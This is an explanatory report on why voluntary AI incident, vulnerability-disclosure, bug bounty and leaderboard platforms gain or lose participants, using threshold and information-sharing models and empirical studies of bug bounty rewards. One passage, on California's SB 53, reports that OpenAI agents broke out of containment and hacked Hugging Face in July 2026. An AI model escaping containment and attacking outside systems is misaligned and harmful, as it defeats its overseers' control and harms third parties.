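# Why some voluntary AI safety reporting and evaluation platforms gain participants and others die

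## What these platforms are and how their success is measured

A voluntary safety reporting platform lets people and companies report problems in software or AI systems when they have no obligation to do so. On a voluntary evaluation platform, participants contribute models, test results or votes, and the operator publishes a comparison. Both depend on outside contributors. Some platforms attract them for a decade or more, while others launch and never receive enough contributions to be useful.

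This report defines four terms that people in the field use loosely. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit to cause harm. A flaw is any condition or behavior of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in answer to an innocent question has a flaw, even though nobody attacked it. An incident is a real event in which a system caused or contributed to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. These distinctions determine what a platform receives. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI problems and found that some accept only vulnerabilities, some only incidents, and some nearly everything.

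### Four kinds of platform

An incident database collects public accounts of incidents and often of near misses. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what qualifies. It held more than 1,200 incidents by late 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025). The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs it with support from donations and partners. Digital Safety Research Institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* lists developers, researchers and policymakers as the database's readers.

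A vulnerability disclosure program is a published channel through which an organization accepts reports of vulnerabilities, with or without payment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers federal agencies a shared, publicly funded platform for their programs. Security researchers among the public submit reports, a contractor screens and ranks them by priority, and the agency that owns the affected system validates the remaining reports and fixes the vulnerabilities (CISA, 2025). The contractor and the agency therefore share triage, the recipient's work of checking whether a report is real, new and serious. The reports' readers are mostly the agency's own staff.

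A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which dates from 2013, covered open-source software, much of it maintained by unpaid volunteers. Under the program's rules (HackerOne, 2026), a researcher first reported a vulnerability to those volunteers and could claim a reward only after they had fixed it and issued a public notice. Pooled donations funded the rewards, with 80 percent of each going to the researcher and 20 percent to the software project.

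A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their results on a shared test or by users' votes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between two anonymous answers, developers supply the models, and the operator and its backers pay for the computing. Developers, buyers and journalists read the ranking. Whether a ranking is relevant to safety depends on what the test measures or which answers voters prefer.

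### The cold start

Edelman (2015) wrote in *How to Launch Your Digital Platform* that "every platform starts out empty." The cold start is the period after launch when a platform is worth little to each participant because few others have joined. An engineer looking for precedents gets no help from a database of a dozen incidents and does not come back. People with incidents to report then see no audience for them.

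Critical mass is the level of participation above which a platform keeps growing without special effort by its operator. *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (ten Kate and Niels, 2024) defines it for platforms that need two groups at once, such as researchers and companies. Operators often try to reach critical mass by seeding, which means adding content or users from another source so that the first voluntary participants find the platform useful. A platform's launch trajectory is how participation changes from opening day through the first years, until the platform grows, stagnates or closes.

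Having few participants at the start probably hurts some platforms more than others. A leaderboard with only two models is almost useless as a ranking, but the first report to a disclosure program can be worth as much as the hundredth if it describes a serious vulnerability that the company did not know about. When a disclosure program receives no reports, however, its staff cannot easily tell whether the software is sound or researchers are not participating.

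### What "voluntary" covers

Few platforms are voluntary for everybody. US federal agencies have disclosure programs because a 2020 directive, BOD 20-01, gave most of them 180 days to create one. Infosecurity Magazine reported at the time that each agency also had to publish "a commitment to not recommend or pursue legal action" over research done in good faith. This is a safe harbor, a promise by contract or law not to punish people who test or report in good faith. The agencies had to take part, but researchers could choose whether to, so the directive did not guarantee any reports. A partly mandated platform therefore still counts as voluntary if some group it depends on can choose not to take part.

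California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, also makes reporting mandatory for developers and optional for the public. The law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel where both groups can report "critical safety incidents," according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days or, if it presents an imminent threat, report it to law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly.

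Even developers have to report an incident under SB 53 only if it meets a threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials held that the event fell below this threshold. Reporting one of the year's best-known AI incidents was therefore voluntary under SB 53.

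OpenAI asked California for a stronger law the following month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California, at the start of implementation, still has to decide how to triage incident reports, among other things.

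Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. This duty does not cover vulnerabilities that researchers have found but no attacker has yet used, and disclosure programs exist largely to catch those. Legal changes like this also affect reporting statistics. If European manufacturers file more reports in 2027 than in 2025, the law will be a better explanation than any change the operator has made to the reporting form.

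### Four endings

People say that a platform has died when any of four quite different things has happened.

Closure means the operator has permanently ended the service. An operator can also close one part and keep the rest running. For example, the software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 but still takes vulnerability reports (curl, 2026).

In a pause, the operator stops taking submissions and leaves open whether they will resume. The Internet Bug Bounty, a reward pool run by HackerOne, paused on 27 March 2026. HackerOne promised to process the reports it already had but gave no date for reopening. The pause immediately affected projects that relied on the pool, including Node.js, a volunteer project whose software runs JavaScript on servers. Node.js had offered rewards through the pool since 2016 and had no budget of its own to replace them. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused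 Due to Loss of Funding*, published by Node.js, says that its maintainers did not make the decision and will keep accepting and triaging reports with the same response times. Any list of discontinued bounties that includes Node.js should therefore note that its disclosure program is still running.

These platforms go dormant without an announcement. The page stays up and the form still works, but nobody submits anything, or nobody reads the submissions. Outsiders can sometimes tell, as with the AI Incident Database, which publishes a day-by-day calendar of submissions, listed in its *Apps and Summaries*, where a long gap would be visible. But a company's private security mailbox can go unread for a year without anyone outside the company noticing.

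Some platforms are one-off events that are meant to end, such as a contest in which volunteers spend a weekend trying to make chatbots misbehave. Their success depends on whether anyone used the findings afterwards, not on whether they continued.

### Three measures of success

The number of participants is the easiest measure to get and the one operators most like to publish. It should count only the people or organizations that contributed in a given period, because registered accounts include everyone who signed up and never returned.

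The confirmed rate is the share of submitted reports that the recipient accepts as real vulnerabilities. It gives some indication of the quality of the reports and how much triage work is wasted.

Information is safety-relevant if it is new to someone who can act on it and could reduce the chance or severity of harm. The most important measure of a platform's success is how much of this information led someone to act, such as by repairing the software or withdrawing a product. This is also the hardest measure to observe, because most of that work happens inside companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could plausibly have the same vulnerability.

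These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical company has a bug bounty and three engineers, who both triage the reports and write the fixes. It changes the bounty's rules every year.

| Year and rules | Participants | Reports | Confirmed | Confirmed rate | Serious weaknesses repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: small rewards, open to all | 40 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 12 |
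| 2: large rewards, open to all | 400 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 8 |
| 3: invited testers only | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 5 |

In the second year, participation rises tenfold and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities doubles, yet the engineers repair fewer serious ones. If each report takes an hour to check, triage grows from 100 hours to 1,000, and the extra 900 hours come out of repair time. In the third year, the share of reports confirmed is the company's highest yet, because the invited testers have learned which reports it accepts and send more of the same, most of them minor. The second year looks best by participation and the third by the share of reports confirmed, but the company's users benefit most in the first.

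The second year is plausible. HackerOne said it paused the Internet Bug Bounty because AI-assisted research had increased the discovery of vulnerabilities and shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them.

Comparing platforms' figures takes some care, even when the labels match. The Internet Bug Bounty accepted only vulnerabilities that the maintainers had already confirmed and fixed, so a high acceptance rate there would result from that entry rule. On CISA's platform, the rate depends on whether reports are counted before or after the contractor's screening. In May 2023 the AI Incident Database had just indexed its 500th incident, drawn from more than 2,500 reports, according to *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023). An incident database can therefore look about five times as large if one counts reports instead of incidents. Leaderboards have no confirmed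 rate in the strict sense, and the nearest equivalent is the share of votes or results that the operator keeps after filtering out the bad ones.

### What to ask of each case

We can compare cases as different as a federal mailbox and a chatbot ranking by asking six questions about each: what seeded the platform, what participants gained, what they risked, who did the triage, who paid, and what changed because of the platform.

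The Internet Bug Bounty, for example, started with existing software, and HackerOne gave priority to widely used projects whose maintainers already responded to reports. Researchers received money and were credited by name in the public notice. They risked working for nothing, since only the first person to report a vulnerability could claim the reward, and even that person could lose it if a maintainer complained of unprofessional conduct. Volunteers did most of the triage, and donors paid for the rewards. The rules ensured that every reward corresponded to a completed repair, a guarantee few other platforms can offer. But the repair might not have mattered much, and someone might have made it without the bounty.

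The risks of taking part are less obvious in AI. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 channels they compared allow anonymous reports. They also warn that when a model has generated sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime, and that few of the channels offer guidance on this. Companies take a risk too, because once they receive a report, they can no longer deny knowing about the problem.

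### The missing failures

Most of the available evidence comes from platforms that survived. Operators publish their numbers when they are rising, but those with an empty database tend to let the domain name lapse, and nobody writes the platform's history. This survivorship bias can make a useless practice look effective. Suppose that 100 platforms launch, 75 of them with seeded content, and that 20 are still running five years later, 15 of them seeded. Someone who studied only the survivors would find that three quarters had used seeding and might well recommend it. But the survival rate was one in five both with seeding (15 of 75) and without it (5 of 25).

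The same limit applies to good studies, such as Longpre and colleagues' comparison of "12 of the most prominently discussed" channels on offer at the time. That selection suited their purpose, which was to build a form that could send reports to working channels. But it included no channel that failed, so the comparison can describe what surviving channels have in common but cannot show that any of those features kept them alive.

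A single platform's internal records from before and after a change suffer less from this, as do archives that keep the pages of programs that have stopped. According to HackerOne's archive of old rules for the Internet Bug Bounty, the team met weekly to issue rewards under the 2023 rules and monthly under those of April 2025, eleven months before the pause. No reason for the change appears in the rules, and it may have been only administrative.

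The failures that did leave records also over-represent platforms that ran into trouble after attracting participants. The Internet Bug Bounty ran for more than twelve years before its pause, and Node.js had paid rewards through it for about ten. Both had long since got past the difficulty of attracting their first participants, which is why they explained their endings and had an audience for the explanations. A platform that never got its first fifty reports rarely announces that it is closing, so there is much less evidence about the platforms that nobody joined.

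## What theory predicts about getting started

Much of the explanation for why nobody joins a platform therefore has to come from theory. Four simple models cover most of the ways a new platform can fail. People with something to report may decide that reporting is not worth the trouble. Companies may read each other's reports without filing their own, or each may wait for the others to join. Reports may also arrive faster than staff can check them.

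### The reporter's decision

Take someone who has already found a flaw and is deciding whether to report it. Reporting is worth it to them if

*p* × (*R* + *K*) > *E* + *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the recipient acts on the report, *R* is the monetary reward, and *K* is what recognition is worth to the reporter, for instance in finding work. *E* is the value of the time the report takes. *C* is the chance of a lawsuit or dismissal multiplied by the damage it would do.

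Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company will act on a report, and would receive $500 and public credit worth $200 if it did. The expected gain is 0.3 × $700, or $210. Writing the report takes three hours at $50 an hour, and there is a 1 percent chance of a legal dispute costing $10,000, so the expected cost is $150 + $100 = $250. Since this exceeds the expected gain, the researcher doesn't report. A safe harbor that cuts the legal risk to 0.1 percent lowers the expected cost to $160, which makes reporting worthwhile. Without the safe harbor, the company would have to raise the reward by about $134, or act on 36 percent of reports instead of 30, to get the same result.

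The formula also covers someone who only wants the problem fixed, since the repair is their reward. If nobody reads the reports, *p* is zero and no reward is large enough to make reporting worthwhile.

People who have not found anything yet must also count the time they would spend searching. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models their decision about whether to search. Each potential searcher has a private cost of searching and some chance of finding a given bug, and if several people find it, one of them wins the prize at random. Every additional searcher therefore makes a bounty less attractive to the others. This is the reverse of a cold start, because a bounty is most attractive to a researcher when no one else has joined, provided that the company really pays.

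### Why companies would rather read than file

Information about incidents is close to what economists call a public good, because companies can benefit from it whether or not they contributed. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) gives a simple example with *N* companies. Each company gains *G* from every other company that discloses its security information. If it discloses its own, it loses *L* through staff time and damage to its reputation.

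Suppose there are ten companies, and each gains 1 (*G*) from every other company's disclosure and loses 4 (*L*) if it discloses. If all ten disclose, each nets 9 − 4 = 5, but a company that stays silent while the other nine disclose gets 9. If no other company discloses, a company that does so loses 4. Staying silent is better by 4 whatever the others do, so all ten stay silent and get zero, although every one of them would prefer 5. Universal disclosure beats universal silence whenever *G* is greater than *L*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of companies, so the condition is easier to meet in a large group. Recruiting more companies therefore increases the benefit of universal disclosure but doesn't make companies more likely to disclose.

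*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) had earlier reached much the same result without assuming any loss of reputation. It models two firms that choose how much to spend on security and what fraction of their knowledge to share. In the simplest version, shared knowledge directly replaces the other firm's spending. If each firm would spend 10 on its own and both share half of what they learn, each can spend 6.67 and get the other 3.33 from its partner. If one firm then stops sharing, its partner has to spend the full 10 but still passes on half, so the firm that stopped needs to spend only 5, which economists call free riding. The partner gets nothing back for sharing, so it has no reason to continue, and once it stops, both firms spend 10 again.

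The same paper includes a case in which sharing leads a firm to cut its own spending so far that its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off financially, and a platform's operator could easily mistake its participation for a security success.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) is more optimistic because it adds customers to the model. When company A shares, it risks a leak that would drive some of its customers away. But customers also trust its competitor B more, because B can learn from A. B can then charge higher prices, which lets A raise its own. A therefore gains from sharing up to a point, and B responds by sharing more as well, though still less than would be best for society. If sharing by one company instead reduces demand for the other's product, the model again predicts that nobody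 shares.

So the disagreement comes down to whether customers reward companies for sharing. Banks buying security software seem more likely to do so than people using a free chatbot.

Most later work has kept the pessimistic starting point. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) surveys 12 game-theoretic studies of sharing threat information and notes that firms often opt out. In AI, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists antitrust concerns, liability and contract terms among the legal barriers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how firms suppress findings from their own investigations because written findings could become evidence of negligence. All of these increase *L*.

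### Waiting for others to join

Even companies that would gain from joining may want others to join first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), analyzes decisions of this kind, using riots as the main example. It defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the next, until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people with thresholds of *x* or lower, then when a share *x* participates in one period, *F*(*x*) participates in the next. Participation settles where *F*(*x*) = *x*.

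The crowd could instead be ten AI companies deciding whether to join a shared incident database. One will join alone, another will join once there is one member, another once there are two, and so on, so all ten join. If the second company's lawyers insist on seeing two members instead of one, the first company remains the only member. An observer would probably conclude that AI companies do not want to share incidents, although nine of the ten have the same attitudes in both cases.

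The average threshold is a poor predictor of how many people join. Granovetter calculated participation in a group of 100 people whose thresholds were normally distributed with a mean of 25. When the standard deviation is low, about six people or fewer join. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, participation jumps to nearly 100.

Luck also matters a great deal. Granovetter considered random crowds of 100, drawn from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common. More than half of those crowds would end with one participant or none. Anyone who compares one successful platform with one failed platform may therefore wrongly credit the difference to design, because the same design could have produced both outcomes.

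On a two-sided platform, each side joins only when participation on the other side reaches a threshold. If researchers come only when five companies are listed, and companies come only when 50 researchers are active, the platform can stay empty indefinitely, but it could also keep running with five companies and 50 researchers. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding about models of this type was that they may have several stable outcomes.

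### When growth is the problem

People also stay away from places that are too full. Granovetter's example is a restaurant, where an empty room puts diners off and so does an unbearable wait. For a reporting platform, the wait depends on triage:

weekly load = reports per week × reviewers per report × hours per reviewer

A team that receives 20 reports a week and has two people spend 1.5 hours each on every report needs 60 hours a week. If it has 75 hours available, it can keep up. If reports double, the work rises to 120 hours a week and the backlog grows by 45 hours every week. After ten weeks the backlog is 450 hours, which is six weeks of work before anyone opens a new report.

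Delay also discourages further reporting, because people who hear nothing for six weeks will lower their estimate of *p*. Careful reporters leave first because they put more work into each report. If the reward is $500, and ignoring recognition and legal risk, someone who puts $150 of work into a report needs a 30 percent chance of success to justify it. Someone who generates a report with an AI tool for $2 of effort needs only 0.4 percent. A congested program can therefore lose its best contributors and keep its worst, and the total number of reports may not show the change.

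AI has probably raised the hours per report as well as the number of reports. Polished writing used to be some evidence of careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) finds that the bottleneck is now establishing whether a well-structured report describes a real vulnerability, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes maintainers spending hours disproving claims that sound credible. *Copilot or Culprit* (2026) finds that reports involving AI tend to be more complete but not necessarily more valid. Maintainers rejected 23.53 percent of AI-generated reproducers, the steps or code meant to demonstrate a bug, compared with 5.14 percent of other reproducers. Good AI screening could reduce the hours per report, but if the number of reports triples, hours per report must fall by two thirds to keep the total load constant. A later section covers curl's actual load.

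### Remedies, and what would count against them

**Seeding** is a strategy the threshold model suggests. In the stalled crowd of 100, persuading any one person to join early brings in everybody else. But if the lowest threshold after the first person's is 40, one recruit brings in nobody. Seeding with imported reports gives the first visitors something to read but doesn't show them that any other company has joined. Seeding has raised activity without creating critical mass if voluntary contributions to seeded platforms fall back to the level of unseeded ones when the operator stops adding material.

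A platform doesn't need a crowd to get started if it is **useful to its first user alone**, for example as a company's own incident log, because that user would join even with no other participants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a government database could attract reports by sending trend analysis and best-practice bulletins back to industry. Free riding may weaken this incentive, because companies would receive the bulletins whether or not they filed reports. Restricting the bulletins to contributors would help, but it would keep safety information from others who could use it. A tool that many companies use privately without sharing anything would be evidence that usefulness to a single user doesn't lead to sharing.

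**Confidentiality** lowers *C* for individuals and *L* for companies. Aviation's confidential reporting, covered in a later section, is a precedent. But Granovetter points out that when people hide their participation, others may not know that their own thresholds have already been passed. A platform can avoid this problem by publishing its member list while keeping members' reports confidential. If a credible promise of confidentiality brings no increase in reports, or only more trivial ones, fear of exposure was not the main obstacle.

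A **mandate** counters free riding by penalizing companies that don't report. In the example of the ten companies, a company is better off by 4 if it stays silent, so a fine of 20 deters silence only if the chance of detection is above 20 percent. Naghizadeh and Liu cite earlier work by Laube and Böhme in which audits and sanctions for hiding breaches raise welfare only under certain conditions, such as low disclosure costs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory reports from AI companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, partly because voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents. A mandate fails if companies file on time but their reports contain nothing anyone can act on.

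Naghizadeh and Liu propose a softer alternative for companies that deal with each other repeatedly. An outside monitor rates how honestly each member reports, and members withdraw cooperation from those with bad ratings. They prove that sufficiently patient companies can sustain nearly full disclosure this way, even when the monitor makes mistakes. But permanent silence is also an equilibrium, so a rating system does not by itself get companies to start reporting. The ratings also give members no incentive to report honestly if those with bad ratings keep receiving everyone else's reports.

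**Entry filters** reduce the triage load by making it harder to submit reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists several that bounty platforms now use. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a payment. Cantina takes a deposit and keeps it if the report is spam. The Node.js program has blocked newcomers with no track record altogether.

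Filters make it harder for researchers to take part but don't affect attackers, who never use the platform. In Oyama and colleagues' model, researchers join until the next one would no longer cover the cost of taking part. A filter raises that cost and drives some researchers away, so attackers find more of the serious bugs first, but the company has fewer reports to check. In their main example, a filter shrinks the pool from about 26 experts to 9. If checking reports is no burden, the company's costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3. With a burden of 0.4 in the model's units, they fall from 16.8 to 15.7. The filter lowers costs once the burden exceeds about 0.21. At these values, a company that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the filter, because it can shrink the pool by paying less.

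Platforms introduced filters to screen out worthless reports. The model contains no such reports, so it leaves out the filters' main benefit. It also leaves out a legal risk to researchers. Oyama and colleagues describe triagers who refused to pay for reports of leaked private keys without proof of exploitation, which the researchers could have obtained only by carrying out an attack.

A fall in valid, serious reports would be evidence against a filter if it cost the company more than the filter saved on triage and rewards. Success per researcher is a misleading test because, in the model, it rises from 1.7 to 2.3 percent while total coverage falls.

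### The sizes of the effects

An operator can't use any of these models to predict how much a $500 reward or a promise of confidentiality will achieve. The next section covers statistical studies of rewards, but some of the other quantities are hard to observe. Oyama and colleagues' result depends on the value of an exploit to an attacker, which they note no company's records contain. When they assumed smaller gains for attackers, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the filter in their main example could change from harmful to helpful.

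Granovetter acknowledges that thresholds are also hard to measure before people act. The order in which members joined gives a rough estimate afterwards. One test used the dates on which women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. The threshold model predicted the final numbers better than standard methods, but only when background characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds. Granovetter adds that finding most thresholds at 0 or 100 percent would in effect falsify the model. For safety platforms, that would mean most companies had decided whether to join regardless of what others did.

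For information sharing, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because it depends on how customers react. In 2003, Gordon and colleagues had little evidence beyond a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of respondents said they notified their industry's sharing center after a security incident, and about 48 percent said they notified nobody. They called for rigorous empirical studies, as did Gal-Or and Ghose.

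## Statistical studies of rewards and participation in bug bounties

Bounty platforms record the date, outcome and payment of each report, so bug bounties have since supplied many of the numbers those early theorists lacked. One of the first studies, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), examined the bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, focusing mainly on cost. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties in three years (SiliconANGLE, *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers*, 2013), or roughly $1,160 each. SecurityWeek reported that such programs could be two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts to find vulnerabilities. Most people who received a reward received only one.

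In 2015, Zhao, Grossklags and Liu published a study of HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. According to Sridhar and Ng's *Hacking for good* (2021), its main results were that programs that paid more received more reports, and that many programs received fewer reports over time. The first result doesn't show that higher pay led to more reports, because companies that pay well may also be better known or have more software to search.

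### After the launch

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2018), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues collected the dated rewards of 35 public programs on HackerOne up to February 2016. The rate of discovery usually peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a program that confirms 50 vulnerabilities in its first week confirms about 20 in its tenth and 10 in its fifty-second. Not every program followed this pattern. The rate was almost constant in Twitter's program, and in the program run by VKontakte, a Russian social network, it peaked months after launch.

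Part of the decline comes from researchers running out of bugs they know how to find. Maillart and colleagues found that each person discovers a limited number of bugs in any one program, probably because each has a particular set of skills. By their estimates, the expected payoff from searching a single program drops to about 35 percent of its initial level by the tenth bug, but rises by about 55 percent for someone who searches across all the programs. These figures leave out the researcher's time, which the data did not include, but they explain why people move on to other programs.

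A program therefore needs many different researchers more than it needs the same ones to keep returning. Across the 35 programs, the number of bugs found was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs. This is only a correlation, and a company with a lot of flawed software would attract more researchers and also have more bugs. Still, Maillart and colleagues recommend that programs focus on recruiting newcomers instead of retaining past contributors, and that they publicize major software updates as if they were launches.

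Sridhar and Ng confirmed the decline with better data. Ng worked at HackerOne, and they had access to both public programs and private ones, which admit researchers by invitation only. Their sample covers more than 3,800 program-months (one program observed for one month) between August 2014 and January 2020. The median program received four valid reports a month. In their preferred estimate, a program received about one fewer report per month for every eight months it aged.

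Opening an aging private program to everyone can bring a new surge of submissions. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Platform Openness*, compared 86 programs that made this change on Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, with programs that stayed private. Opening brought about 23 more submissions a week, including six previously unreported vulnerabilities. Two alternative estimation methods gave smaller gains of about 16 submissions and three new vulnerabilities. Most of the surge faded within three or four weeks, after which activity resumed its earlier decline from a higher level.

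Only a fifth to a quarter of the extra submissions were new vulnerabilities, so companies had to review four or five extra submissions for each one they found. Programs gained about seven more weekly submissions and two more new vulnerabilities for each year they had waited to open. But companies chose when to open, and some may have waited until they had new software to test or enough staff to handle the reports.

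A program whose reports fall by 60 percent in the first ten weeks is doing about as well as the median program. Some of the decline may be a good sign, because fixed vulnerabilities can no longer be reported.

### Competition between programs

If security researchers move to wherever the easy bugs are, one company's new program should reduce the number of reports other companies receive. Maillart and colleagues tested this on 1,212 program-months of data. For each additional program that launched in a given month, existing programs received about 1.2 fewer reports each. The loss was smaller for older programs, although Maillart and colleagues had expected the oldest to lose the most. In their most detailed model, the loss disappears when a program is about 16 months old, perhaps because the people most attracted by novelty have already left by then.

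Sridhar and Ng object that the causation could run the other way, because companies may launch bounties when they see existing ones receiving plenty of reports. They therefore used the number of publicly reported data breaches over the previous nine months as an instrumental variable for launches. Breaches in the news may push companies to start bounties, but shouldn't directly change how many bugs researchers find in another company's software. With this method, each launch reduced reports to existing programs by only 0.07 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

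The objection doesn't refute the earlier result, because if launches tend to follow busy periods, the simple correlation should understate the effect of competition. Platform size more likely explains the difference. HackerOne had 80 public programs when Maillart and colleagues collected their data, so one launch was a bigger event than it would be a few years later, when the platform had many more researchers. Private programs, which only the later study included, also have a steadier group of contributors.

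The later study also does not show that competition is harmless. Its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of 0.07 reports per launch. At that rate, 30 launches in a month would reduce an existing program's reports by about two, which is half the median.

### Google's reward increase

The best evidence on the effect of money comes from Google's main bounty program, where rewards had barely changed since 2013. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for the most sensitive targets from $31,337 to $101,010, with smaller increases or none for less important ones. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, by Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), all affiliated with Google Research, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July to December 2024.

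Wang and colleagues' main dataset has 957 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, after Google's engineers removed duplicates and invalid reports. For comparison, they used two Google programs whose published rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. These had 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers. They left out anything connected to special grants and events. They ended the main analysis in December 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for bug hunting became popular.

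Google received 35.4 vulnerabilities a month before the increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of 37 percent. The comparison programs rose by 11 percent. A difference as large as Google's would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.007), but a before-and-after average can also rise because reports were already climbing. Wang and colleagues therefore ran three further tests:

- A regression discontinuity design fits one line to the months before July and another to the months after, then measures the gap between them in July. The gap was 10 vulnerabilities a month, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 8 fewer to 28 more.
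- A regression kink design looks for a change in the slope of the line, in case researchers needed months to find anything. The result was again too uncertain to distinguish from no change.
- A Chow test checks whether two separate lines fit the data better than a single line. They did (*p* = 0.004), though this cannot show what caused the break.

Wang and colleagues conclude that they have no definitive evidence of a causal effect on the total. The increase also disappeared when they excluded vulnerabilities in Google's cloud products, which had been about 40 percent of the program. Google had launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in some of the extra reports. However, a large grant in December drew top researchers away from the remaining program, which may have hidden a real increase there.

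The evidence is stronger for the bugs Google most wanted. Vulnerabilities in the most sensitive domains, which Google calls Tier 0, rose by three a month, and their share of the total went from about 1 percent to 7 percent. These vulnerabilities did show a statistically significant jump in July in the regression discontinuity analysis (*p* = 0.028). Google's reviewers also marked about 28 vulnerabilities as having exceptional merit in the six months after the reward increase, compared with 27 in the previous 18 months. Both increases remain when the cloud products are excluded. Over the same period, the share of bugs in ordinary Google applications fell by about half, which suggests that some researchers changed targets.

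After the reward increase, about as many new researchers arrived each month as before, but a small group of them found unusually many bugs in their first six months. Existing participants also found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. None of the highly productive newcomers had transferred from Google's other bounties, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether they had come from other companies' programs, in which case Google would have gained partly at those companies' expense.

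Wang and colleagues suggest that bug bounties have two kinds of participants. Professionals treat bug hunting as a major source of income and respond to higher pay. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make the report worth writing.

### What an extra report costs

Economists summarize how reporting responds to rewards as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. Google's average payment per vulnerability rose by 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175, while the number of vulnerabilities rose by 36.6 percent. The elasticity is therefore 36.6 / 177, or about 0.21. The figures below are from Wang and colleagues.

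| Type of vulnerability | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0 the estimate is 7.24, with an interval from 2.2 to 32.4. The interval is wide because the whole increase amounts to about 18 bugs. The response also depends heavily on what counts as high value, since it was barely larger for bugs of high or critical severity than for bugs in general.

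Suppose a small program pays $500 for each of 10 valid reports a month and doubles the reward. With an elasticity of 0.2, it gets 12 reports and its monthly bill rises from $5,000 to $12,000. The two additional reports cost $3,500 each, because the program also pays double for the 10 it would have received anyway. With an elasticity of 1.34, it gets about 23 reports, and each additional one costs about $1,400. By the same calculation, Google paid roughly $11,500 for each additional vulnerability, though it also received more serious ones on average.

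Sridhar and Ng had earlier estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program on HackerOne. In their model, doubling the bounty brings in about half a report more each month. The similar results from two different methods are reassuring, but both methods rely on the average reward, which depends on how serious the bugs are as well as on the prices a company sets. In Google's comparison programs, the average payment rose by 76 percent although the published rewards stayed the same. If some of the 177 percent rise in Google's average reward also came from a more serious mix of bugs, its prices rose by less than that, and researchers responded to them more strongly than the elasticity of 0.21 suggests. Sridhar and Ng, who had no data on severity, also think their estimate is probably too low.

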